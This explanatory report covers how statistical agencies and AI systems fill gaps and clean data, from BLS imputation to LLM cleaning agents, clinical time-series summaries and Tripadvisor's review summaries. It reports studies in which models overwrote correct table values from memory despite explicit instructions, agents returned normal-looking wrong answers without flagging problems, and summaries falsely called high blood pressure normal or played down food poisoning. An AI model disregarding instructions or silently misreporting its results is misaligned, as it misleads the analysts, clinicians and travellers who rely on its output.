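Imputation is common even without a shutdown. Loewenstein and colleagues found that BLS now imputes the rents of nearly 40% of the homes in its survey, mostly because nobody responded and less often because the home was empty. Homes without a response differ from the others. For example, single-family homes are missing more often than apartments, and their rents can change at different rates. The current method also tends to overestimate rent increases for missing homes because it gives too much weight to the large increases that come with new tenants. One alternative the researchers tried lowered the estimate of annual rent inflation by up to 0.25 percentage points.

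They still expect the bias in the final index to be modest, since their methods gave similar results. Most errors correct themselves, as the October one did, because BLS compares a home's next reported rent with the imputed one. An error becomes permanent only if the home leaves the sample before responding again, and about a sixth of the homes leave each year.

BLS publishes some figures on imputation, but they can be hard to interpret. Its main measure of how much of the sample it used counts both collected and imputed prices. For rents, that includes every eligible home, much as the pump company reported 100% complete data after filling its gaps. BLS separately reports how many homes supplied a rent and how many were empty, which gives a better idea of how much it observed.

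Each month, BLS also publishes the sources of its imputed prices for goods and services. According to BLS's *Imputation*, "home cell" imputation uses prices for the same type of item in the same area. "Different cell" imputation uses prices from outside that group, so its estimates are likely to be less accurate. Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025) reported that the different-cell share rose from 9% of imputed prices in February 2025 to 36% in August. BLS's *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent* shows it was still 38% in October 2026. These are shares of imputed prices only, so they don't show how many prices BLS imputed.

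The same table has a column for carry-forward, which is 0% in every month from November 2025 to October 2026. For October 2025, when BLS used carry-forward for all its survey prices, the table has only dashes. BLS's *Imputation source for the housing survey, percent* also leaves that month blank. Someone who relied on these tables to monitor carry-forward would not see that BLS had used it that month.

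### A neural network for missing spending data

BLS did consider machine learning for another gap left by the shutdown. It uses data on household spending to decide how much weight to give each item in the CPI. The Census Bureau, which collects these data for BLS, gathered none in October and November 2025. The gap matters most for the chained CPI, which uses spending data for each month to account for people switching between products when prices change. The government uses this index to set tax brackets. In simulations with data from 2022 to 2024, leaving such a gap unadjusted raised the annualised inflation rate for the second half of the year by an average of 0.58 percentage points.

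One candidate was an echo state network, a neural network for data that change over time. The connections from the inputs to the artificial neurons, and among the neurons, are random and stay fixed (BLS, 2026). Only the connections from the neurons to the output are fitted to the data, so training is fast and needs only a form of linear regression. BLS repeats the process with new random connections and averages the predictions. The network forecasts national spending on many items together, using their past spending and current prices. BLS had been developing it to improve early estimates of the chained CPI, for which prices arrive many months before the spending data, but for October 2025 most of the prices were missing as well.

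Stockburger and Perrins (2026), in *Addressing missing consumer expenditure data due to the 2025 lapse in appropriations*, compared the network with four simpler methods by deleting data from earlier years and trying to reproduce the real results. The network's estimates of monthly spending were off by 0.11% on average, the largest error of the five. Reweighting, which gives more weight to the responses BLS did have, was off by 0.08%. In a test on the main CPI, the network missed the actual annual inflation rate by 0.013 percentage points, compared with 0.047 for reweighting, but all five methods gave 2.8% after rounding.

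BLS chose to reweight the responses it had. Its interviewers ask about the previous three months, so households interviewed in other months reported some of the affected spending. For August and September spending, only one of the usual three rounds of interviews remained, so BLS triples the weight of those responses. For July and October, two rounds remained, so it multiplies the weight by 3/2. Data on smaller purchases come from weekly diaries, which had no entries for October or November, so BLS doubles the weight of the September and December diaries.

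This assumes that people buy similar things in all four months, but they buy turkeys mostly for Thanksgiving. One of the two expert panels BLS consulted gave turkeys as an example of a highly seasonal product that might need a more sophisticated method, such as the neural network. But both panels gave priority to publishing on time, according to BLS's *2025 Federal Government Shutdown Impact on Consumer Expenditure Surveys (CE)*. They also encouraged BLS to keep researching better methods, and one asked it to explain any new method publicly well before using it. BLS decided not to publish a chained CPI for October 2025 because it lacked both the prices and the spending data.

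## Language models that clean data tables

BLS rejected a neural network for its missing spending data, but many companies now let language models clean whole tables. Parmar, Mehta and colleagues write in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) that cleaning has historically taken 60–80% of a data engineer's time and that companies now routinely use language models to reduce this. A cleaning agent is a language model that can also run code on the table. In *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues divide its work into standardising formats (such as turning "7th April 2021" into "20210407"), correcting wrong values and filling gaps. After reviewing hundreds of papers, they concluded that few such agents had been fully studied and put into practice.

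### How an agent decides what is an error

*Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026) describes an agent that first profiles a table by computing each column's range, gaps and duplicates. For the pump company, the profile would show 94 readings of 50 degrees, two of 80 and four blanks. The agent then lists possible problems, checks them with code and proposes rules, such as an accepted range of temperatures. Finally, it decides what to do with each suspect value. A simple agent would replace or delete the value, but Fadlallah's can also flag it, preserve it as possibly valid, send it to a person, or reject a repair that lacks evidence.

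Deciding whether an unusual value is an error is hard, because the table doesn't show whether 80 degrees means a hot pump or a bad sensor. Researchers can test an agent against a clean copy of the data, but someone with a real table has no such copy. A rare true value can look identical to an error, which is also why NASA's software flagged readings from the ozone hole as possible errors.

Sometimes a table doesn't contain the information needed to tell whether an unusual value is an error. *HUGO-CS* (2026) is a dataset on spraying metal powder to form solid metal, built by using a language model to extract results from articles. One aluminium sample had an elongation (how far it stretches before breaking) of 60.3%, against an average of 4.7% for similar samples. The researchers checked the article and found that the figure was correct and that an extra processing step explained it, so they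 kept it.

### An experiment with seven setups

Fadlallah tested seven setups on three datasets, about German loan applicants, patients and radiation monitors. Each setup ran three times on each original dataset and three times on a version with planted errors, for a total of 126 runs. Only the versions with planted errors had known answers. Each of these contained 30 to 33 errors, such as blanks, impossible values and duplicate rows, and five "valid signals", unusual but plausible values that a cleaner should leave alone.

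One setup used only fixed checks written in code, with no language model. Another gave a language model only the column descriptions and some sample rows. The first of the other five also gave the model the profile, and each later setup added one more capability.

Fadlallah scored detection with F1, which combines recall, here the share of planted errors that the setup found, with precision, the share of its flags that were planted errors:

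F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either precision or recall is low. The table shows averages over the nine runs with planted errors, so each row's F1 only roughly matches the formula.

| Setup | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unsafe repairs | Unnecessary repairs | Valid signals preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks, no language model | 0.687 | 0.484 | 0.561 | 0.064 | 0.167 | 1.000 |
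| Model with descriptions and sample rows | 0.074 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0 | 0.222 | 0 |
| Model with profile | 0.727 | 0.200 | 0.307 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.556 |
| + running code | 0.884 | 0.267 | 0.402 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| + reference documents | 0.928 | 0.277 | 0.407 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| + ranking of sources | 0.804 | 0.264 | 0.376 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| + cautious repair policy | 0.885 | 0.302 | 0.421 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed checks had the highest F1, at 0.561, compared with 0.421 for the best language-model setup. They found nearly half of the planted errors, while every language-model setup found less than a third. The test somewhat favoured the fixed checks because the planted errors included blanks, duplicates and impossible values, which such checks look for. The language model's flags were more often right once it could run code.

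Six of the seven setups never proposed the known correct value as a replacement, and the seventh did so in 2.8% of the relevant repairs. About a third of the planted errors were blanks, and deleting a value can remove the only evidence of what it was.

The most cautious setup made no unsafe or unnecessary changes, but it also made no repairs. Its policy doesn't explain the lack of bad changes, because the rates of both kinds had already fallen to zero when the model gained the ability to run code. It was also the slowest setup, averaging 139 seconds per run on the original data, while the fixed checks took less than a tenth of a second.

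### What the valid signals show about over-cleaning

Over-cleaning means changing or deleting values that were right. Four of the setups that could see the profile scored zero for preserving valid signals in the last column of the table, but none of them overwrote a valid signal. Repairing one would have counted as unsafe, and all four had an unsafe rate of zero. Fadlallah counted a signal as preserved only if the setup first flagged it as a possible problem and then chose not to repair it, so a setup that never noticed the five signals also scored zero.

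This is only weak evidence that language models don't over-clean, because these models made very few repairs. Each repair was counted as safe, unsafe or unnecessary, so the three shares add up to 1 in any run with a repair and 0 in any run without one. Averaged over nine runs, they add up to 0.44 for the setup that could run code, 0.56 for the one with reference documents and 0.22 for the one with ranked sources. Those three setups therefore attempted repairs in only 11 of their 27 runs.

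The fixed checks attempted repairs in every run, and they over-cleaned. About 17% of their repairs changed something that was not a planted error, although some of those cells may have had real faults in the original data. Another 6% were unsafe, presumably because they changed planted errors that the checks should have left for a person, since the checks changed none of the valid signals they flagged.

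For this model, missed errors were a bigger problem than over-cleaning. But the model, gpt-oss-20b, is small and saw at most ten sample rows. It did much better in *Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026), where it was given full data files and detailed instructions for preparing a British survey and produced 78% of the required variables correctly. Its poor results in Fadlallah's test are probably due partly to how little of the data it could see.

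### Dirtier tables and subtler errors

Spreafico, Tassini and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Pipeline*, tested how performance changes as a table gets dirtier. They planted errors in 100 rows of US property data at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and gave the resulting tables to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. General-purpose models found outliers much less reliably as outliers increased, and general cleaning also got worse. The models filled gaps about equally well at every error rate, but they often missed disguised gaps, such as a −1 entered for "unknown".

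The pump company's filter similarly misses failures once they are common. Spreafico and colleagues didn't test whether the models failed for the same reason.

Some errors are invisible in any single row. In *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025) added 10 to every booking lead time in a hotel dataset, but only for 2016. None of their four models detected the error, since each value looked reasonable on its own. The task was also hard for people. Two data scientists had an hour with the dataset, which contained other planted errors too, and did not improve it.

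The models' repairs could be worse than the original errors. In a table of food consumption, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly flagged that fish consumption seemed too high in landlocked countries such as Nepal and Afghanistan, but it then multiplied their figures by 0.3, a number with no basis in the data. In the hotel dataset, Bendinelli and colleagues had blanked the country in 70% of the Portuguese bookings for 2016 and 2017. These data were missing not at random, meaning that whether a value was missing depended on the value itself. The models almost never repaired these gaps correctly and typically filled them with "Other". A report based on that table would show a false collapse in Portuguese bookings.

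These models are now old, but Parmar and colleagues tested somewhat newer ones, including Claude 4 Sonnet, on 100 government tables with planted errors. Claude's F1 for finding errors was only 0.191 when it worked alone, and rose to 0.465 when a second copy criticised each proposal. Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to gain as much, but its low score when working alone was mostly due to answers in an unreadable format, and stricter formatting instructions removed nearly all of the gain.

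More recent models can do much better. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2027), released in November 2026 ahead of its journal issue, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, three large Chinese models and four smaller ones, but not Claude or Gemini. In one table of US hospitals, most of the errors were names and numbers with a character replaced by "x". GPT-6.1-Sol repaired the columns that identify each hospital with an F1 of 0.94. That score requires a precision of at least 0.89, so the model can't have over-cleaned these columns much.

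### Repairs from memory

A language model can repair a hospital's name because the hospital appeared in its training data. To test how much this matters, Yang and colleagues copied each table, replacing real names with invented ones and keeping the errors in the same cells. A cleaner that relied only on the table's contents should do about equally well on both versions, provided the copy still contains the information needed for the repair.

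The clearest result comes from a table of films in which 190 rows listed three consecutive years instead of one, so a film from 2015 might have "2014 2015 2016". DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the right year for 91% of these films when the table gave their real titles, but for 18% when it gave invented titles made from English words and the same three years. Always choosing the middle year would have been right for 88%. The other three large models showed the same pattern, so all four were evidently recalling when the films came out instead of using the fact that the middle year was usually right.

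Other repairs became impossible after renaming. In the same 190 rows, a web name such as "american_ultra" replaced the film's official database number, which a person would have to look up. DeepSeek supplied the right number for 78 of the real films but for none of the invented ones, whose numbers were random. The model may have learnt the real numbers from its general training data or from the test table itself. Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek and several smaller models ten rows at a time and asked for the next row, and found no evidence that the models had memorised the tables.

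Recall is often useful, but it can also replace a true value with an outdated one. Suppose a hospital moved to another city last month and the model's training data are a year old. The table has the new city, but the model recalls the old one, treats the mismatch as an error, and "corrects" the table. Like carry-forward, this replaces a new value with an old one, but it affects only the rows where something has changed, which are the most important rows if the table exists to track change.

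Yang and colleagues tested a version of this by giving well-known films a different director. For example, their table listed Stanley Kubrick as the director of *Taken* (2008), which Pierre Morel directed. They told the models to clean the table but leave correct values alone, and counted the assigned directors as correct. They then repeated the test, telling the models to trust the table over outside knowledge.

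| Model | Directors overwritten, ordinary instructions | Directors overwritten, told to trust the table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 53 of 57 | 0 of 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57 of 57 | 10 of 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 of 57 | 12 of 57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 of 57 | 23 of 57 |

A person who knew about films would probably have made the same correction as the models in the middle column, since Kubrick died in 1999. The last column is more worrying, because three of the four models kept overwriting values after an explicit instruction not to. When the film had an invented title, no model inserted the real director, which confirms that the title triggered the change.

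The problem may be smaller for less famous facts. When Yang and colleagues assigned new cities to hospitals and breweries, no model restored the old city for more than about 4% of the hospitals or 14% of the breweries, even with the ordinary instructions. They did not test real changes that happened after a model was trained.

A model's memory can also be more accurate than the answer key. The hospital benchmark places Helen Keller Memorial Hospital in the wrong Alabama county, and three of the large models lost points for correcting it. In a benchmark of medical articles, the supposedly clean copy contains dates that a spreadsheet seems to have scrambled. *TabClean* (2026), a system that uses language models to write reusable cleaning programs, made 461 repairs there that matched the key, but Yang and colleagues found that 434 of them reproduced the scrambled dates. High scores on such tests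 therefore don't always mean the cleaning was good.

### When a cleaning error changes the conclusion

Most of these tests count wrong cells, but a reader of the final report cares more about whether the conclusion is right. Nixon and colleagues tested this using data from a study that has followed young people in England from age 14 to 32. They asked eight models that can run on an ordinary computer to prepare 102 variables, and compared the results with a version prepared by experienced researchers. They then ran the same six simple regressions on the researchers' data and on data from the best and worst of the models that produced usable output.

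The best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave exactly the same six results as the researchers, even though it had got about 14% of all the variables wrong or left them out. The worst, Ministral 3 14B, had recoded some missing incomes as 1 instead of −1, so the analysis treated them as a real income category. This changed two conclusions about income at age 32:

| Comparison | Researchers' data (95% interval) | Ministral's data (95% interval) |
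|---|---|---|
| In paid work at 19, against everyone else | −£38.6 (−64.2 to −12.2) | +£10.6 (−14.8 to 36.0) |
| White and Black African participants | £54.2 (−6.04 to 114) | £165 (106 to 224) |

A mistake in Ministral's code erased a clear difference between people who had and hadn't worked at 19, and made an uncertain difference between ethnic groups look large and clear. The code ran without warnings and its variables looked normal. The researchers found the mistake only by comparing the data with their own version cell by cell. The three regressions on body mass index barely changed, so the damage depended on which variable contained the error.

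People make such mistakes too. Nixon and colleagues cite a review that found coding errors in a quarter of the economics and political science papers it examined.

Silent failures are also common when agents do the whole analysis. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined an agent called DS-STAR on 1,054 data-analysis tasks. It scored zero on 580, and in 405 of those it gave a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting a problem. In one example, an agent combined two tables and lost a year of data because one table lacked that year. The code ran as written, so no error message appeared.

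### Safeguards against bad repairs

Fadlallah recommends separating detection from repair, and the results support this. On the hospital table with invented names made of syllables, DeepSeek detected errors in the identifying columns with an F1 of 0.73 but repaired them with an F1 of 0.16. Its flags would have been useful to a person, but most of its repairs replaced one wrong value with another. An agent can report the flags and leave the values unchanged.

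Requiring an agent to support its objections with evidence also helps. In tests by Parmar and colleagues, a second model that criticised cleaning plans sometimes invented problems, and the first model then dropped correct steps. Letting the critic run code, and telling the first model to act only on criticism that cited specific data, produced plans 5.3 percentage points better than a single model's. Giving a single model the same code tools without a critic did not improve its plans.

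Yan and colleagues built a system that blocks some faulty operations before they run. If an agent searches a country column for "United States" and the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", the system rejects the search and shows the agent the actual values. It does this only when it has a complete list of the column's values, because a value missing from a partial preview could still be in the column. Silent errors fell from 405 to 289 across the 1,054 tasks, but more than a quarter of the tasks still ended in one.

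Doubtful values need a different approach because no check on the table alone can settle them. Fadlallah's agent keeps them or sends them to a person. *Do decisions about outliers and influential effects matter?* (2026), which concerns studies that combine earlier results, recommends going back to the source of each outlier and correcting any mistake the researcher can document. It would leave out any outliers that remain unexplained, whereas Fadlallah would keep them. But it also recommends publishing the result with and without them so readers can see whether the choice matters.

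Nobody can review every odd value in a large table. In *Outlier Impact*, Ting, Gorbachev and Shen (2026) suggest judging a data point by how much it changes the final estimate instead of by how unusual it looks. This is a sensible way to decide what to review first, but the result depends on which estimate is used. Removing the pump company's two readings of 80 lowers the mean by only 0.6 degrees, but it reduces the number of sites over the limit from two to zero.

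Fadlallah's agent makes its repairs with reversible scripts, which keep the original values and log each change with the evidence for it. Anyone with the log can reconstruct the earlier table, so the repairs lose no information. All 72 scripts in the experiment ran successfully, but there were too few repairs to tell much about how well the method would work on a heavily edited table. Readers can also use the log to find bad repairs without a clean copy of the table. For the pump company, the log would list two readings of 80 and four blanks, all replaced by 50.

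## AI summaries of patients' sensor readings at home

Even when a repair log preserves every original value, many people read only the final narrative summary. If it leaves out an abnormal reading, they have no reason to look for one. This matters in home monitoring of people with dementia, which uses blood-pressure cuffs, scales, and bed, motion and door sensors. Clinicians have to piece together a patient's day from separate plots and alert logs, so a short daily summary from a language model could save them a lot of work. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (Shukla, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries from models given the raw numbers almost never mentioned abnormal readings.

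### Which events a summary should mention

The test used TIHM-1.5, a public dataset covering 56 people with dementia over 2,803 patient-days (one patient-day is one person's data for one day). It includes heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, sleep and movement between rooms. The researchers kept 100 patient-days for testing and used the rest to develop their prompts.

They used fixed rules on the raw data, without labels from doctors, to determine which events each summary should mention. The normal ranges were 50–90 beats per minute for heart rate, 90–140 mmHg for systolic blood pressure, 60–90 mmHg for diastolic blood pressure and 35.0–37.5°C for temperature. A value outside its range counted as an abnormality, and values that stayed outside the range for at least 30 minutes also counted as a duration event.

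For a summary y of a day with the set of events F, recall is:

Recall(y) = (number of events in F that y mentions) / (number of events in F)

A mention had to name the vital sign and describe it as abnormal, as in "high blood pressure". Every event had equal weight, so missing a systolic pressure of 141 counted as much as missing one of 190.

### How much the models left out

Four small open models received two text versions of the data. One contained the raw readings, and the other contained summary statistics, such as each measurement's average, minimum and maximum, with markers for abnormal values. A larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, received plots with the normal limits drawn on them.

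| Input | Model | Abnormalities reported | Duration events reported | AlignScore | Clarity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0.32 | 3.27 |
| Raw numbers | Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.31 | 4.00 |
| Raw numbers | Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 0% | 0.39 | 1.70 |
| Raw numbers | Gemma 3 27B | 2.1% | 0% | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| Statistics | Llama 3.2 3B | 18.8% | 0% | 0.23 | 3.38 |
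| Statistics | Llama 3 8B | 33.3% | 40% | 0.28 | 4.00 |
| Statistics | Gemma 3 12B | 27.1% | 20% | 0.39 | 1.87 |
| Statistics | Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 60% | 0.39 | 1.79 |
| Plots | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 100% | 0.16 | 2.71 |

The last two columns show standard measures of text quality, which did not reveal the problem. AlignScore estimates how well a source supports the statements in a summary. It was highest for a model that reported 2.1% of abnormalities and lowest for Gemini, which reported the most. When the four small models got statistics instead of raw numbers, they all reported more abnormalities, but none of their AlignScores rose.

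AlignScore misses omissions because it checks only whether the data support what a summary says. A summary can leave out a high reading and still score well, even if it includes very little. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored clarity by rating coherence, readability and professional tone, none of which depends on the patient's blood pressure. Llama 3 8B scored 4.00 for clarity both when it reported none of the abnormalities and when it reported a third of them.

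Checking whether a summary mentions each type of measurement doesn't reliably catch missing abnormalities either. When Llama 3.2 3B was given statistics, its summaries mentioned 99% of the available types but only 19% of the abnormalities.

One AI model can make fewer false statements than another but omit more. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026), a comparison of AI captions for videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer factual errors than the smaller Qwen3.8-27B but omitted more, and it wrote the shortest captions of any model in the study. A test that counted only false statements would have ranked Gemini above Qwen.

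### A systolic pressure of 177

On 20 April 2019, one patient in the dementia dataset had a systolic pressure of 177 mmHg, above the limit of 140. The model's summary read, "Blood pressure remained within normal limits." The sentence is clear and on topic, but it misses the high reading, so recall for this event is zero. It is more harmful than not mentioning blood pressure, because it gives clinicians a reason not to check the readings.

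This error is easier to detect than most omissions because the sentence is false, and someone could catch it by comparing it with the raw data. A summary that never mentioned blood pressure would contain no sentence to check.

Recall can also make a summary look better than it is. Another patient's systolic pressure reached 188 at 14:36 and was still 178 at 17:55. The summary described it as abnormally high but gave a peak of 150 and placed the episode between 13:00 and 13:30. The recall formula still counts this as a mention, so an auditor also needs to check the values and times.

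### How much the test exaggerates the failure

The near-zero scores for raw numbers are probably too harsh. A summary that gave the systolic pressure as 177 without calling it high would score zero, although any doctor would know that it was high. The prompt for raw numbers made this omission more likely because it called for trends and significant spikes or dips but gave no normal ranges. The prompt for statistics listed the ranges and included an instruction to write "Abnormally High" or "Abnormally Low". The prompt for plots supplied sentence templates containing the words needed to satisfy the matching rule.

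The scores for statistics are harder to explain away, because these models missed 63% to 81% of the abnormalities even though they had the normal ranges, the required wording and markers for the abnormal values.

Gemini received only plots and the small models received only text, so Gemini's results don't show that plots are better than numbers. *Twice Upon a Time* (2026) made a fairer comparison by testing the same models on data in both forms. GPT-5 averaged 0.610 with plots and 0.563 with numbers, while GPT-4o did slightly worse with plots (0.517 against 0.540). Because these differences are small, much of Gemini's advantage probably came from its being a stronger model with a more explicit prompt.

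Gemini's perfect score for duration events is also weak evidence. All the duration scores are multiples of 20%, which suggests the test contained very few such events, perhaps only five. If Gemini found five out of five, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall would run from about 48% to 100%.

### Tests of newer models

Shukla and colleagues tested only models from 2024 and 2025. Studies from later in 2026 use different tasks and mostly smaller models, so they don't show whether the strongest current models still leave out abnormal readings.

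The closest test to home monitoring used intensive-care records. It appears in *A Cost-Effective Multimodal LLM Reasoning Framework for Question Answering* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.4 mini got 50% right overall and Kimi 2.6, a large Chinese model, got 49%. GPT-5.4 mini chose the correct summary of a patient's data 93% of the time, which is encouraging, but recognising a good summary among four is easier than writing one. It got only 45% of the questions about missing data right. It scored 25%, no better than guessing, on whether to keep monitoring a patient or escalate the case.

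Smaller models did even worse on recordings of the heart, brain and sleep. *PhysioBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models that could read the signals as plots or numbers. The best had an F1 score of 0.376, averaged over the possible answers, compared with 0.363 for random guessing.

Even a good score doesn't prove that a model used the readings. *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested four specialised systems with and without the data. One, ChatTS, identified patterns correctly 59.9% of the time with the data and 59.2% without it. About 30% of its answers changed between the two tests, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

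A model can also analyse the data with code instead of reading it directly. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026), newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, write programs that search the data for anomalies. One line of code can find every systolic pressure above 140, so a current model with code tools should have little trouble finding these readings, but it could still leave them out of the summary.

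For events defined by fixed limits, a clinic could take a simpler approach and run a program that lists every abnormality, then print the list beside the summary. Shukla and colleagues already had such a program, because they needed the list to score the models. Alternatively, the program could supply the facts and the language model could only put them into words. In *Decoupling Perception from Description*, Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used this second approach to write training data for a small model, which then described data with several measurements more accurately than GPT-5.4-nano.

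Fixed limits don't help with everything a family or doctor might want to know. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) describes a relative receiving AI summaries of data from an older woman's home sensors. Several sensors detected movement in the kitchen, but when she was outdoors the system had only her watch's step count and a sensor in the front foyer. The summaries therefore overemphasized the kitchen and underreported her time outside. The model also described her activity as "minimal movement" without data on what was normal for her, so the researchers gave it her averages and ranges for the past 30 days.

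### Setting a limit on omissions

Most medical records are text, and no numerical limit separates their important sentences from the rest. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system that shows the reader source sentences that an AI summary may have wrongly left out. They set its sensitivity with conformal calibration, which measures how often a cut-off fails on documents with known answers and uses the result to bound how often it will fail on new ones. The bound holds on average if the new documents come from the same population as those used for calibration.

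The simplest version has one cut-off, and CARE uses it to flag unsupported sentences in the summary. Suppose there are n test documents, and in a share R of them at least one unsupported sentence escapes the flag. The system chooses the cut-off with the fewest flags that satisfies:

(nR + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the highest acceptable failure rate, which Bedi and colleagues set at 15%. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next document as a failure. With 350 documents, up to 51 may fail, since 52/351 is just under 15%. The new document is equally likely to be any of the 351, so its chance of failure is also at most 15%.

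Omissions need two cut-offs, because a sentence matters only if it is both important and missing from the summary. The procedure is:

1. GPT-5 labels each source sentence as important or unimportant, using a summary written by a person as a guide. It also labels whether the AI summary covers the sentence. An important sentence that the summary doesn't cover is an omission.
2. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, rates the importance and coverage of each sentence five times without seeing the human summary. The system averages the ratings to get scores between 0 and 1.
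3. The system considers 441 pairs of cut-offs, in an order fixed beforehand. The first pair shows the reader every sentence, and later pairs are generally stricter.
4. For each pair, it calculates what share of a document's omissions the reader would not see, averages this over the documents, and tests whether the true average could be above 15%. It continues while the p-value is at most 0.05 and stops at the first pair that fails.
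5. From the pairs that passed, it uses the one that shows the reader the fewest sentences.

This second method is called Learn-Then-Test. With 95% confidence, every pair of cut-offs that passed keeps the average share of hidden omissions at or below 15%, so choosing the most convenient pair doesn't weaken the guarantee. The smallest possible p-value with n documents is 0.85ⁿ, so the method needs at least 19 documents. When Bedi and colleagues instead set the importance cut-off first and added a coverage cut-off afterwards, the average share of hidden omissions rose to between 19% and 50%, above the 15% limit.

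### The cost of the guarantee

CARE kept the average share of hidden omissions between 2% and 10% on five sets of documents, comfortably below the target. Counting all omissions together, it recovered 89% to 92% of those that GPT-5 had labelled. For long documents, however, the reader had to look at most of the source:

| Documents | Source sentences per document | Share shown to the reader | Omissions recovered |
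|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | 7.9 | 26% | 90% |
| Transcripts of medical visits | 52.0 | 29% | 89% |
| Hospital records | 115.3 | 62% | 90% |
| Sets of notes for discharge summaries | 358.5 | 66% | 91% |
| Biomedical articles | 169.3 | 72% | 92% |

In a sample of 16 hospital records, GPT-5 judged 574 of 1,808 sentences important, and the AI summaries had omitted 279 of those 574. Two clinicians who labelled the same records found similar numbers. The summaries omitted only about 17 important sentences per record, but CARE showed the reader 71 sentences, of which roughly one in five was a real omission.

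The guarantee also permits some omissions in every document, as long as the average share stays low. At least one omission remained hidden in 56% to 94% of the long documents. The bound also relies on GPT-5's labels for what counts as an omission. When Bedi and colleagues rescored 15 medical visits with labels from two clinicians, the average hidden share was 6.7% for one clinician and 21.0% for the other.

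Three clinicians tested CARE in 75 reviews. They found 50.4% of the omissions without it, and found or were shown 79.0% with it, in about the same time. The 79.0% includes omissions that CARE flagged even if the clinician ignored the flag. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, which could have been chance. In an automated check, their edits reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without CARE. There is therefore little evidence that CARE made the final summaries more complete.

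### Learning from doctors' old summaries

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, aim for a shorter list, without a guarantee. They train a small model on summaries written by clinicians instead of asking a large language model which sentences are important. They used 5,000 hospital admissions with 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence by whether its content appeared in the clinician's summary, and the small model learnt to predict those labels.

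For a new admission, the small model ranks every sentence and keeps the top 100. A language model then checks which of these the AI summary covers, and the system shows the reader those it leaves out. This takes 18 to 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, about a sixth of the cost of having a language model rate every sentence.

Two clinicians reviewed suggested omissions from Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of 25 admissions. For each summary, they saw up to ten suggestions from OmitEHR and ten from a system that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance, without knowing which system had made each one.

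| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56%) | 83 (33%) |
| Confirmed by both | 71 (28%) | 17 (7%) |
| Confirmed by at least one, per summary | 5.64 | 3.32 |

OmitEHR's suggestions were clearly better, and in 24 of the 25 admissions both clinicians confirmed at least one of them. The exact rates are less certain because each suggestion came with a short AI-written explanation that may have made it more persuasive, and the review included no deliberately unimportant sentences to test how readily the clinicians would agree.

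A model trained on past summaries may also learn to ignore whatever clinicians habitually leave out, much as NASA's ozone limit reflected what scientists had already seen. Checking only the top 100 sentences keeps costs down, but on average they included only 52% of the sentences whose content appeared in the clinician's summary. OmitEHR never checked the other 48% for omissions.

The review measured the precision of the suggestions but not their recall, so nobody knows what share of the important omissions OmitEHR found. To find out, clinicians would have had to read each admission's entire record, about 580 sentences.

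## Tripadvisor's AI summaries of hotel reviews

Hotel reviews are public, so outsiders can check an AI summary of them more easily than a summary of a patient's record. In July 2026 the British consumer organisation Which? checked summaries on the travel site Tripadvisor, which puts an AI-written summary of guests' reviews at the top of many hotels' pages. Which? found summaries that left out or played down reports of food poisoning and sexual harassment. Tripadvisor says its system looks for the most common themes, so a rare problem may not appear even if it is serious.

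### What Which? found

The Riu Palace Santa Maria is a five-star resort in Cape Verde. Tripadvisor's summary described its cleanliness as "spotless" and said its restaurants earned "rave reviews". When Which? checked in March 2026, the hotel's reviews contained 102 mentions of food poisoning. Which? points out that this doesn't necessarily mean 102 guests had it. Between December 2025 and April 2026, guests posted 32 one- and two-star reviews. In 14 of them, the guest wrote that at least one person in the party had become seriously ill.

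At least 412 people who say they fell ill after staying at the hotel have joined a group legal action. The hotel's owner, RIU, says that its Cape Verde hotels follow the strictest international hygiene standards and that outside consultants certify them.

Which? also asked Tripadvisor's chatbot, Ollie, about the risk of food poisoning at the resort, and it answered that this was "quite unlikely". This answer is harder to excuse than the summary, because the question was specifically about illness. Tripadvisor said Ollie is still in development and uses a selection of reviews chosen for detail and recency.

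At the Kaia Coracesium in Turkey, several guests reported repeated sexual harassment by male staff in the summer of 2025. Two wrote that an employee had followed their daughters to ask for their social media details. Tripadvisor's summary called the service "friendly", with "lapses" that a few guests had noted. Which? takes this as evidence that the system had picked up the harassment reports and toned them down. But "lapses" could also refer to slow waiters, and a reader can't tell from the summary what the word refers to.

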